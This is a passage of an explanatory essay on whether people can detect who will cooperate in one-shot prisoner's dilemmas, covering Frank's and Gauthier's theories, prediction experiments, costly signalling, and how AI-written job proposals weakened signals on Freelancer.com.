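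| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who checks | Cooperator who doesn't check | Defector, if cooperators do whatever pays them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 75% | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 to $2.50, depending on how many check |
| 90% | $1.50 | $1.80 | $2.80 |

When fewer than 75% cooperate, checking is worth the effort. Defectors then meet only each other and earn less than cooperators, so cooperation spreads. When more than 75% cooperate, nobody checks, defectors earn more, and defection spreads. The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators.

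If checking were free, cooperators would always check and defectors would disappear. If checking cost 20 cents, the population would settle at 90% cooperators. If it cost more than $1, cooperators who checked would earn less than defectors who met only each other, so there would be no reason to cooperate.

So a high rate of cooperation doesn't show that people are reading each other accurately. In this example, three-quarters of strangers deserve trust, and many people trust them without checking. The example also assumes that a cooperator can become certain about a stranger by checking, which the studies of lies and faces suggest nobody can do.

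### How accurate the readings must be

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier considers how two kinds of people fare when they can read each other only imperfectly. A straightforward maximizer always does what benefits him most at the time, so he defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she takes to be like herself and defects against everyone else. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) quotes Gauthier's assumption that others can discover which kind someone is "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

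His condition depends on three quantities:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognize a straightforward one, who exploits her.

Suppose Anna is a constrained maximizer and Ben is a straightforward one. Each starts from the $1 that a player gets when nobody cooperates. Anna meets someone like herself with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they cooperate, which earns her an extra $1. She meets someone like Ben with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* he exploits her, which costs her $1. On average she gets

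1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

Ben gains only when he exploits a constrained maximizer. That happens with probability *rq* and earns him an extra $2, so on average he gets

1 + 2*rq*

Anna does better than Ben when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* must be more than three times *q*. It must be more than 11 times *q* if only a tenth are, and more than twice *q* even if nearly everyone is.

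Gauthier leaves out cases in which one constrained maximizer recognizes another, but the other doesn't recognize her and accidentally exploits her. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds these cases. With the payoffs used here, the condition keeps the same form if *p* is the chance that a constrained maximizer recognizes another one, and *q* is the chance that she mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one. To meet the condition, a judge who is equally good at spotting both kinds must be right more than 75% of the time when half the population is constrained, and more than two-thirds of the time when almost everyone is.

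That is a demanding standard. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a ratio of about 1.15. The skilled judge in the invented example of 400 players trusted 80% of cooperators and 60% of defectors, a ratio of 1.3. In that group, where 75% cooperated, she would have needed a ratio above 2.3 to meet the standard. If people read each other's characters no better than they read lies, a conscience would not be an advantage in this game.

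Larger gains from cooperation make the standard easier to meet. Here, cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $2. If it gave the other player $10, and half the population were constrained, the ratio would need to be only a little over 1.2. At about $14, even the lie-detection judges would be accurate enough. Visible honesty might therefore be an advantage when a small sacrifice greatly benefits someone else, even if people read honesty badly.

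Franssen also objects that Gauthier's calculation treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing what kind of person to be, *r* depends on what they choose. Franssen thinks the argument may work only for one person who joins a population that already follows simple rules. Someone who expected few others to be constrained would need to read people very accurately to benefit from becoming constrained, and if everyone thought this way, they would all be right to defect.

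### Players who expect others to notice

Capraro and Halpern work out when cooperating pays for a player who expects others to notice a change of plan. Their condition uses four letters:

- *b* is the benefit that cooperating gives the other player.
- *c* is what it costs the person who cooperates.
- *β* is the chance, in the player's opinion, that the other player will cooperate if nothing puts them off.
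- *α* is the chance, also in the player's opinion, that the other player will notice a switch to defection and defect in return.

A player who cooperates expects *βb* − *c*. If she defects, she saves the cost, but the chance that the other player cooperates falls to (1 − *α*)*β*, so she expects (1 − *α*)*βb*. Cooperating is at least as good when

*αβb* ≥ *c*

In the dollar game, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so *α* times *β* must be at least a half. If Anna thinks Ben is 75% likely to cooperate, she should cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that he would notice her switching. If she thinks he is less than 50% likely to cooperate, she should defect even if she is sure he would notice.

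Bond and DePaulo's figures give a rough idea of how noticeable a switch might be. Judges labeled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, so lying raised the chance that a statement was judged a lie by only 8 percentage points. If *α* were 0.08 and *β* were 0.75, cooperating would be worthwhile only if its benefit to the other player were at least about 17 times its cost.

The model correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller. Capraro and Halpern also apply it to games with many players, and argue that most rival explanations miss at least one of the patterns found in experiments. *α* is only a belief, so Ben may stay honest because he overestimates how much he reveals. But to gain from his honesty in the way Frank describes, he needs Anna to know about it.

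### Faking the display

Mimicry seems to be a problem for Frank's theory. If Ben could look as if he had a conscience without having one, he would get the loan and keep the $500. Others would copy him until looking that way was no longer evidence of a conscience.

According to Collins, Frank replies that emotions are hard to fake. If they were easy to fake, people would have stopped relying on them, and there would be nothing to gain from faking them. A blush, for example, is hard to fake because most people can't blush at will.

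Collins isn't convinced, because faking seems easy and many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. He considers two reasons mimics haven't displaced honest people. The benefits of faking might be small, but then it is puzzling that people trust displays of emotion so much. Or cheats might be caught too often for faking to be worthwhile, in which case it is mostly reputation that keeps people honest.

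Frank's own equilibrium contains cheats, so the existence of some successful psychopaths doesn't refute him. His reply explains why people would abandon a worthless display, but it is weaker on how reliable a display must be, because a display could survive for a long time while being right only slightly more often than chance.

Reed and DeScioli's experiment suggests that acted anger can win larger offers. Online participants divided one dollar with a partner, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The partner, played by an actress trained to look either angry or neutral, first sent a demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70% of the money, participants offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, which people often insist on anyway, her expression made no difference.

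Reed and DeScioli conclude that an angry face makes a doubtful threat more believable. That is a fair reading, since the face mattered only when the threat was hard to believe. But the participants were responding to rehearsed anger from an actress who had no money at stake. She needed training, and the sums were tiny, so it may be harder to fool a colleague over $500. Still, Ben doesn't have to fake an emotion perfectly if Anna is a poor judge of it.

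### Whether a guilty player is in a prisoner's dilemma

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the game theory behind Frank's account. They argue that it needs something like Gauthier's constrained maximization, and they endorse the game theorist Ken Binmore's argument that constrained maximization makes no consistent mathematical sense. The payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything the players care about. If Ben would rather cooperate than cheat Anna, then defecting isn't his best choice, and he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

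Suppose that cheating a cooperator brings either player guilt that feels as bad as losing $1.50. The $3 from cheating is then worth only $1.50:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | $2 each | Anna $0, Ben $1.50 |
| **Anna defects** | Anna $1.50, Ben $0 | $1 each |

Each player now does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so even two people with consciences may defect if neither is sure the other will cooperate.

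Ross and Dumouchel think emotions can commit people in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. They see emotions as social signals whose meaning depends on cultural conventions, and reject the idea that emotions are inner states that faces reveal. In their view, these signals help people settle which game they are playing.

Frank could accept much of this. Payoffs in money or surviving children can form a prisoner's dilemma even if the players' feelings turn it into a different game, and natural selection acts on the number of surviving children. Ross and Dumouchel also say that Frank identified a real phenomenon. But their account changes where we should expect displays to work. If the meaning of a display is a convention, the display should reassure people who share the convention and may fail between strangers from different cultures.

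MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds a similar problem in Gauthier's own theory. The disposition to cooperate might force people to cooperate whatever they prefer at the time, in which case they aren't choosing freely. It might instead be a new preference for cooperating with like-minded people, but then nothing constrains them. MacIntosh favors the second reading, which fits a guilty Ben quite well.

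He also points out that a disposition to cooperate is no longer useful to the person who has it once it has led the other person to cooperate. If Ben could switch off his conscience when Anna handed over the money, he would have good reason to do so, and she would therefore have no reason to lend. Guilt may be useful because people can't easily drop it. Gauthier kept feelings out of his main argument to avoid making it too easy, though he expected societies to teach people to feel guilty about cheating.

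The philosopher Peter Danielson studied a cleaner version of the same idea by designing computer programs that could read each other before playing the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A program's strategy is fixed, so reading it shows what it will do. One of his most successful programs cooperated only when that was necessary to get the other program to cooperate. It did as well as a constrained maximizer against most opponents, and better against programs that always cooperated, because it exploited them. Visible commitment can therefore benefit a conditional cooperator even if it exploits others when it can.

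### Commitment in evolutionary models

Most models of how cooperation evolved use the prisoner's dilemma, and explain cooperation by kinship, repeated meetings or the choice of partners. Some later models use games in which one player moves first, such as the trust game. A receiver loses money by returning it, but if senders know that a receiver is committed to returning it, they send more, and the receiver can end up better off than a selfish one. The players need not be related or ever meet again.

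The same reasoning explains uncooperative behavior. In the game that Reed and DeScioli used, people often reject low offers, which leaves both players worse off. A model of helpfulness can't easily explain this, but people known to reject low offers receive better ones, and so get a larger share of the same dollar. Some commitments can evolve even though they make the group as a whole poorer.

These models show that guilt and anger could evolve for the reasons Hirshleifer and Frank gave. The models depend on players knowing who is committed, and in several of them players learn this from a record of past behavior. That supports Collins's suspicion about reputation. Ben's conscience could help him a great deal in an office where people know how he has treated others, even if Anna can't see it in his face.

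## Whether people can tell who will cooperate

Frank's theory depends on people noticing each other's consciences, and researchers can test this directly. They let strangers talk, then have them play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. They ask each player to predict what the others will do and compare the predictions with what happened. This is closer to Anna's problem than judging clips of liars is, because the players meet face to face and gain by fooling each other.

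### Predicting a game that everyone expects

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment of this kind and published it in 1993 as *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. They put 99 students who had never met into groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that every member would then play the dollar game once with each of the other two. The students could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each partner and predicted what that partner would do, which gave 198 predictions.

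The choices were secret. Frank and colleagues used the same payoffs and groups of three in their study of economics students. They paid each player a single sum that combined the winnings from both games with a random amount, so that nobody could work out who had cheated them.

In the prediction experiment, students cooperated in 74% of cases. Their partners' predictions compare with those choices as follows:

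| Prediction | Times made | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 161 | 130 (81%) | 31 (19%) |
| Defect | 37 | 16 (43%) | 21 (57%) |

Overall, the students were right 76% of the time. Chance accuracy was 65%, and they would have scored 74% by always predicting cooperation. Their predictions of defection show their skill more clearly. Defections made up 26% of all choices, but when a student predicted one, it happened 57% of the time. The odds ratio is about 5.5, twice that of the skilled judge in the earlier invented example.

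One result from 99 students could easily be too good. Sparks and colleagues ran three new studies, then combined them with Frank's and with two others, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). All six told the players about the game before they talked. These are the results for Brosig's study and the three new ones:

| Study | Players | Minutes of talk | Size of group | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
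|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks, study 1 | 60 | 25 | 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks, study 2 | 84 | 30 | 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 | 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

Sparks and colleagues meant study 1 as a pilot for something more ambitious, but when it found no accuracy, they designed study 2 to copy Frank's method more closely. The pooled odds ratio across all six studies was 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Leaving out study 3, in which the players knew their choices would be revealed, lowers the ratio to 1.99.

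People probably can tell who will cooperate, but the exact figure is uncertain because the six results differ by more than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues suggest that bigger groups dilute the conversation, since the one study that found no effect had the biggest groups, but that is a guess based on one study. They also left out anyone who openly said they would defect. Partners always believed these people, so including them would have raised the scores.

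### A surprise game after small talk

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, got a very different result by keeping the game secret. They recruited 105 students for a study called "Small Talk Among Strangers" and filmed them chatting for ten minutes in groups of three. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. Each student had $3 per partner to keep or give to that partner, and the experimenters doubled anything given. Students chose to give about 66% of the time.

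The students then guessed how their partners had treated them, earning $1 for each correct guess. They were right 109 times out of 206, against 108.1 expected by chance. When they guessed how their two partners had treated each other, they were right 112 times, slightly below the 116.5 expected by chance. More than 90% of the students made the same choice toward both partners, so there was a consistent tendency to detect.

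Seventy other people watched the films without knowing about the game until afterward. They got 228 of 409 guesses right, against about 210 expected by chance. That was close to statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), but the whole advantage came from people judging the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and think these viewers may have paid more attention. Another 35 people knew in advance what they would have to guess, and did no better than chance. Different people's guesses about the same choice also agreed no more than chance would produce.

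Players seem mostly to have assumed that their partner would choose as they had, whether that was to give the money or keep it. Their guess matched their own choice in 87% of cases. They guessed after choosing, so some may have been making excuses for themselves. Once the analysis controlled for players' tendency to expect their own choice from others, they expected slightly more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation.

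### What changes when people know about the game

Players who expect the game can talk about it beforehand. By the end of the conversation, Ben may have decided what to do and will probably have said something about it, so Anna has a statement to judge. Manson and colleagues argue that this turns the task into lie detection. But lie detection can't fully explain how well people predict cooperation, because they are worse at detecting lies, with an odds ratio of only about 1.4 in Bond and DePaulo's data.

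The conversation also changes what people do. *Predictable and predictive emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) cites five studies in which promises increased cooperation even though nobody could enforce them. Two players who like each other and make a deal may both keep it, while two who don't get on may both defect. Anna could then predict Ben's choice without reading him, by assuming he will make the same choice as she does. In the surprise game, where the players had made no deal, this assumption did not help them predict each other's choices.

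This could account for some of the accuracy in the announced games, though it is hard to say how much. Anna might not care, since a deal that both sides keep is as good for her as a correct reading of Ben's character. It matters more for Frank's theory, which depends on people being able to recognize honest people before dealing with them.

People can sometimes predict each other's choices in surprise games too. Manson and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues in which strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted online. In a 1997 Japanese study, only players who scored high on general trust made accurate predictions.

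Split-or-steal television shows offer a version with much larger sums. Two contestants talk for about 30 seconds, then each secretly chooses whether to share a jackpot or steal it. If both share, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *How much is convenient to defect?* (2014) cites a study by Darai and Grätz in which 54.5% of contestants shared, so always guessing "share" would be right only slightly more than half the time.

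In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed people a similar Dutch programme and asked how likely each contestant was to share. The estimates averaged 7 percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who stole, about the same as the 8-point gap between lies and truths in Bond and DePaulo's data. The viewers correctly expected women to share more often, and also contestants who volunteered a promise, even though any contestant could make one.

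Viewers tend to expect less cooperation than players do. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, viewers who spent a few seconds on each of 94 players predicted that 59% would cooperate at the start of a repeated game, but 75% did. Manson's viewers also expected too little cooperation, while the players in Sparks's studies expected too much. Meeting someone in person may make people more trusting but no better at choosing whom to trust.

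### Smiles, folded arms and a robot

If players can sometimes tell who will cooperate, something in the other person's behavior must be helping them. According to Manson and colleagues, Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than players who showed contempt. It made no difference whether the smile was the cheek-raising Duchenne kind. That fits the doubts about whether Duchenne smiles are special, but it also means that most people can produce the useful smiles at will.

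DeSteno's team filmed pairs of strangers talking, then had them play a surprise game in which each could give some of their tokens to the other. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands, and touched their face gave fewer tokens. The researchers added the four gestures together because none of them means much alone.

A person who leans back also changes their tone, expression and much else, so observers might have been reacting to those changes instead of the gestures. To isolate the gestures, DeSteno's team had people talk to a humanoid robot whose movements the researchers controlled. People expected the robot to give them fewer tokens when it made the four gestures than when it made others. This is good evidence that the gestures affect observers, but it can't show that they reveal anything about people, because the robot had no intentions.

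Manson and colleagues tried to repeat the result, using DeSteno's instructions for counting the gestures. Two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study agreed almost perfectly on the counts. Students who kept the money from both partners averaged 5.1 on the combined count, and students who gave to both averaged 4.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither the players nor the viewers used the gestures in their guesses.

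There are several possible reasons. In a group of three, it may not be clear whom someone is leaning away from. DeSteno's game let people choose how much to give, which may reveal a small effect that a choice between two options would miss. His players' choices were also less secret, so some may have been protecting their reputations. The most worrying reason is that his team started with 12 gestures and kept the four that best predicted the result. There are 495 ways to choose four gestures from 12, and a combination that works well in one sample may not work in the next. Levine found the same problem with cues to lying.

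### People who decide by feeling

Frank's theory also predicts that people who follow their feelings will cooperate more than people who calculate. Emma Levine, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation*, tested whether they do and whether other people expect them to. In one experiment, 364 people learned that a player in a prisoner's dilemma had been asked how he or she decided. Half saw the typed answer "based on emotion", and half saw "based on reason". Of those who saw "emotion", 61% predicted that the player had cooperated, compared with 23% of those who saw "reason".

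They were right about the direction, since players who relied on emotion cooperated more often in later experiments. But those players tended to cooperate only when they thought their partner had cooperated, while players who relied on reason tended to defect regardless of what they learned about their partner. The emotional players therefore behaved rather like Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

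These results support Frank's claim that feelings promote cooperation. People's guesses about what the player felt also fit the claim, since more than 90% of those who thought the player had mainly felt compassion predicted cooperation. But the results give little evidence of whether the feelings are visible, because the observers read a short typed answer that a defector could type just as easily. A player who knew that "emotion" attracts cooperation would have good reason to write it. For the same reason, Ben might tell Anna that he is following his heart.

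### Choosing partners

Sparks and colleagues asked their players whom they would like to play with again, and found only suggestive evidence that people preferred those they had predicted would cooperate. Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, centered their experiment on the choice of partner and found that people chose badly.

Groups of 14 students sat in two teams of seven, in full view of each other. They first played five games with random, unidentified partners, which showed how cooperative each student was. In later games they could pick partners from the other team. In the two rounds of the experiment, students who had never cooperated went unpicked 7% and 8% of the time. Those who had cooperated in more than two of the five games went unpicked 23% and 21% of the time. When students had to bid for partners, they also tended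 to offer more for the defectors.

Myagkov and Orbell had expected the choices to be no better or worse than random, and they repeated the experiment because the first result surprised them. They conclude that defectors are better at seeming trustworthy than their victims are at detecting them. That conclusion is a little too strong, because only 27 of the 234 students were in the most cooperative group. The students could also see the people they were choosing among, but they didn't have the half hour of conversation that Frank's players had. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that free choice of partners will bring honest people together.

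### Measured accuracy and Gauthier's threshold

The experiments can be roughly compared with Gauthier's condition. In the dollar game, the condition requires *p*/*q* to be more than 3 if half the population are constrained maximizers, and more than 2 even if nearly everyone is.

Suppose Anna expects cooperation from 70% of the people who will defect, so her odds of expecting a defector to cooperate are 2.33 to 1. With the pooled odds ratio of 2.19, her odds of expecting a cooperator to cooperate are 2.33 × 2.19, or about 5.1 to 1, so she judges about 84% of cooperators correctly.

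Two cooperators recognize each other only if both judge correctly, so *p* is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.70. If a defector can exploit Anna only when she misjudges him (a probability of 0.70) and he correctly sees that she is willing to cooperate (0.84), then *q* is 0.70 × 0.84, or about 0.59. The ratio of *p* to *q* is about 1.2, far below 2, let alone 3.

Frank's students did better, but they wouldn't have met the standard either. They expected cooperation from 89% of cooperators and 60% of defectors, a ratio of about 1.5. In a population with as many cooperators as theirs, the ratio would have to exceed about 2.4.

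Larger gains from cooperation would help, as they did with lie detection. If half the population are constrained maximizers and cooperating costs $1, a ratio of 1.2 is enough when the other player gains a little over $11. At Frank's ratio, a gain of about $5 is enough. Favors like that aren't rare. Telling Ben about a job opening takes Anna very little effort, and the news might be worth a great deal to him. A $500 loan is different, because she has much more to lose.

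Anna could also improve her ratio by being more suspicious. If she trusted only 20% of defectors, she would trust about 35% of cooperators at the same odds ratio, and her ratio would rise to 1.8. But it can never exceed the odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 2.19, she could meet Gauthier's condition only if more than 84% of the population were constrained maximizers, and she would have to turn away nearly all of them. If the odds ratio were 5.5, as in Frank's experiment, trusting 20% of defectors would give a ratio of 2.9, which is enough once slightly more than half the population are constrained. The case for visible honesty in games like this one therefore depends heavily on whether Frank's result or the pooled one is more accurate, and the pooled figure draws on many more people.

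## Costly signals of intention

Smiles and promises are weak evidence of cooperation partly because a cheat can smile and promise as easily as anyone else. Anna would learn more if Ben did something that would lose him little if he meant to repay her but a lot if he didn't. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

### Spence's example

Employers often can't tell how good a worker is until long after they hire them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could solve this problem even if it taught nothing useful. In its example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. A course costs the less able workers 1 per unit of length, counting time and effort as well as fees. It costs the more able workers half as much, perhaps because they find it easier.

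Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has completed a course of a certain length and 1 to everyone else. The table shows pay minus the cost of the course for workers who take it.

| Length of course | Less able worker | Able worker | Who enrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Only the able |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Only the able |
| 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Nobody |

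Only the able enroll if the course length is between 1 and 2. Employers then learn exactly what each worker is worth, which confirms the beliefs that led them to offer two wages. If the course is shorter than 1, everyone enrolls, and employers who pay them all 2 soon find that many are worth only 1.

The sorting can be wasteful. A course of length 1.1 sorts workers as well as one of 1.9, but the longer one costs each able worker 0.95 instead of 0.55. If half the workers are able and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With the course, the less able get 1 and the able keep less than 1.5 after paying for it, so everyone is worse off. But if only one worker in five is able, the average is 1.2, and an able worker who takes a course of length 1.2 gains by keeping 1.4. Spence accepts that sorting also has some value to society because it helps put the right people in the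 right jobs.

Employers may also require a course that doesn't help them distinguish able workers from less able ones. Suppose half the workers are able, and employers pay 1.5 to anyone who has taken a course of length 0.4 and 1 to anyone who hasn't. After the cost of the course, the less able keep 1.1 and the able keep 1.3, so everybody enrolls. Employers then never see a worker without the course, so they can't find out whether they are wrong about such workers. A costly requirement can therefore last for a long time without revealing anything about the people who meet it.

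### Whether honest signals have to be expensive

Biologists had a similar puzzle about animals. Weak peacocks would benefit from looking strong, so it isn't obvious why peahens can rely on a male's tail. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that such displays are honest because they are a burden only a healthy male can bear. This idea, called the handicap principle, became the leading explanation of honest signals after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to support it. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the idea is wrong and that biologists accepted it anyway.

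In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) say that biologists misread Grafen. In his model, a bigger display costs a high-quality animal less than a low-quality one, and this difference keeps the display honest. In their more general model, a reliable signal can have any cost for honest animals, and they can even benefit from producing it. Honesty depends on the trade-off each animal faces between what it would gain from a bigger display and what it would lose.

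In Spence's example, less able workers avoid a course of length 1.2 because it would cost them 1.2, so they never pay that cost. If the able workers enjoyed the course and would take it without any reward, it would sort workers just as well and waste nothing.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested this on 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to give the sender a prize of 1,200 forints, or about $4. Receivers earned the same amount for rewarding a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

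In some versions of the experiment, the "high" symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the other symbol, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. In these versions, senders chose the symbol that matched their quality 71% of the time, compared with 56% when the extra cost was 1,500 for everyone and 49% when there was no extra cost. It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use the high symbol, used it for free or received 100 forints for it.

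Even in the versions with the most honest signals, the receivers made the right choice only 58% of the time, although they could have reached 71% by always following the symbols. The game lasted only 20 rounds, so they might have improved with practice.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Written job applications show how a costly signal can work or fail outside the laboratory. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between 2021 and 2024. A language model scored about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely the freelancer had tailored them to the job.

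Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Scoring one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Freelancers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on each application.

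In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals for freelancers. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that freelancers spent longer on scored lower. By mid-2024, scores no longer predicted how well freelancers did the job, and a better proposal was worth only $14.85.

Easier writing alone need not have caused this. If Spence's course became ten times easier for everyone, employers could ask for one ten times as long and still attract only able workers. But if the course is equally hard for both kinds of worker, no course length will separate them. A language model can write as good a proposal for a weak programmer as for a strong one, so employers can't restore the difference by asking for better proposals.

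Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals gave employers no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to charge more, and without a way to show their ability, they lost work to cheaper rivals. This probably overstates the damage so far, because real proposals were still of some use to employers in 2024.

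*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer, also finds that cover letters became less informative, but it finds no effect on wages or on how often employers and freelancers matched. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which wages fell by only 5% and hiring by 1.5%, so the main change was in who got the jobs.

Experimental results are consistent with this. In a study reported by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improves weaker applicants' cover letters most but doesn't win them more interviews, because it mostly improves standardized passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people, which can help honest applicants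 only if recruiters can identify those letters.

### Why intentions are harder to signal

The evidence is better for signals of type, such as "I am able", than for signals of intention, such as "I will not cheat you". The Freelancer study compared people's proposals with how well they later did the job, and found that the two were linked until proposals became easy to fake. The studies of intention below include no comparable test.

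There is also a theoretical reason to expect signals of intention to work less well. In Spence's example, both kinds of worker gain the same amount, 1, if employers think they are able. But a cheat often gains more from trust than an honest person does. Suppose the loan is worth $200 to Ben if he repays it, because he can drive to work, and $700 if he doesn't. Anna might ask him to paint her apartment first, to prove that he is serious. If the work costs him $100 of effort, he will do it whether he is honest or not. If it costs him $300, he will do it only if he plans to cheat her.

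The demand would reveal Ben's intention only if it cost an honest Ben less than $200 and a dishonest one more than $700. Leaving a $900 watch with Anna until payday would meet both conditions, since an honest Ben would get it back and lose nothing. But the watch is also a commitment device, because even if Ben had planned to cheat, he would be better off repaying. Anna could therefore rely on the watch without knowing anything about his character.

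Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* describes job candidates as signaling both their quality and their interest in the job. Interest is closer to an intention, and a candidate who can produce a tailored letter in seconds no longer shows much interest by sending one.

### Taxi drivers in Belfast and New York

Taxi drivers have to judge strangers' intentions quickly, and a mistake can kill them. At least 250 livery cab drivers were murdered in New York City between 1990 and May 2002. In Belfast, drivers also feared sectarian attacks. *Streetwise* (Gambetta and Hamill, 2005) examines how drivers in the two cities decided whom to pick up. Gambetta and Hamill interviewed and observed drivers, dispatchers and passengers. In Belfast they interviewed 45 people and found 49 attacks involving taxi drivers reported in local newspapers from the previous 30 years.

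In their theory, a sign of good intentions is reliable if honest passengers can show it but robbers would find it too hard to fake. A smile or a necklace with a cross isn't reliable, because anyone can use one. Looking like a middle-aged woman is, because a middle-aged woman does so without trying and a young male robber would find it very hard. Gambetta and Hamill also expected drivers to trust familiar faces and people coming out of respectable places. Drivers often said that they relied on gut feeling, but their choices largely fit the theory.

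Drivers use most of these signs to judge what kind of person a passenger is, and have to infer his intentions from that. A physical disability might reassure a driver because it would make an attack difficult, whatever the passenger intended.

Interviews can show how drivers decide, but not how often they are right. Drivers find out when they have picked up a robber, but not when they have driven past someone harmless. False suspicions can therefore last a long time. For example, many people in Northern Ireland wrongly believe that Catholics have closer-set eyes. Such mistakes hurt honest passengers, and some look for their own ways to signal that they are trustworthy. Lawrence Otis Graham, a Black academic, waved a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get taxis to stop.

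### Religious communes

Some groups make newcomers prove that they mean to stay. A commune that shares its food and work attracts people who want to eat without working. If it demands sacrifices early on, such as giving up alcohol or contact with outsiders, people who plan to leave after the winter have little reason to join. People who plan to stay can make up for the sacrifices over many years. Unlike Ben's loan, membership is worth more to the honest person than to the cheat, so the same sacrifices can deter cheats without deterring honest people.

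Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested this idea in 2003 with historical records of 83 American communes from the nineteenth century. Communes that demanded greater sacrifices from their members tended to last longer, but only if they were religious. If the demands worked only by keeping out uncommitted people, they should have helped secular communes too. Perhaps members have to see a sacrifice as sacred before it binds them together. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a group that is already close can ask more of its members. Hard rules might also have helped communes survive by changing their members, even if the members could not tell who was committed.

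### Cooperating without looking

People trust a colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a game. In each round, Ben receives a sealed note of how much he would gain by letting Anna down. He may read it before he decides whether to help her. Anna sees whether he read it and what he did, then decides whether to continue playing with him.

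Suppose Ben earns $10 each time he helps, and there is a 90% chance of another round whenever Anna continues. If he always helps, he can expect $100 in total. The envelope usually contains $20, but one time in ten it contains $300. Anna gains $10 when he helps and loses $200 when he doesn't.

If Ben looks and finds $300, he will take it, because that is more than the relationship is worth to him. A partner who helps only when the temptation is small would cost Anna an average of $11 a round, so she would be better off without him. But if she ends the game as soon as he looks, letting her down would earn him $48 on average, which is less than $100. Ben therefore does best by never looking and always helping.

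More generally, cooperating without looking can last if the relationship is worth more than the average temptation, while someone who looks every time will keep cooperating only if it is worth more than the largest temptation. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Many settled on cooperating without looking, although some settled on always defecting.

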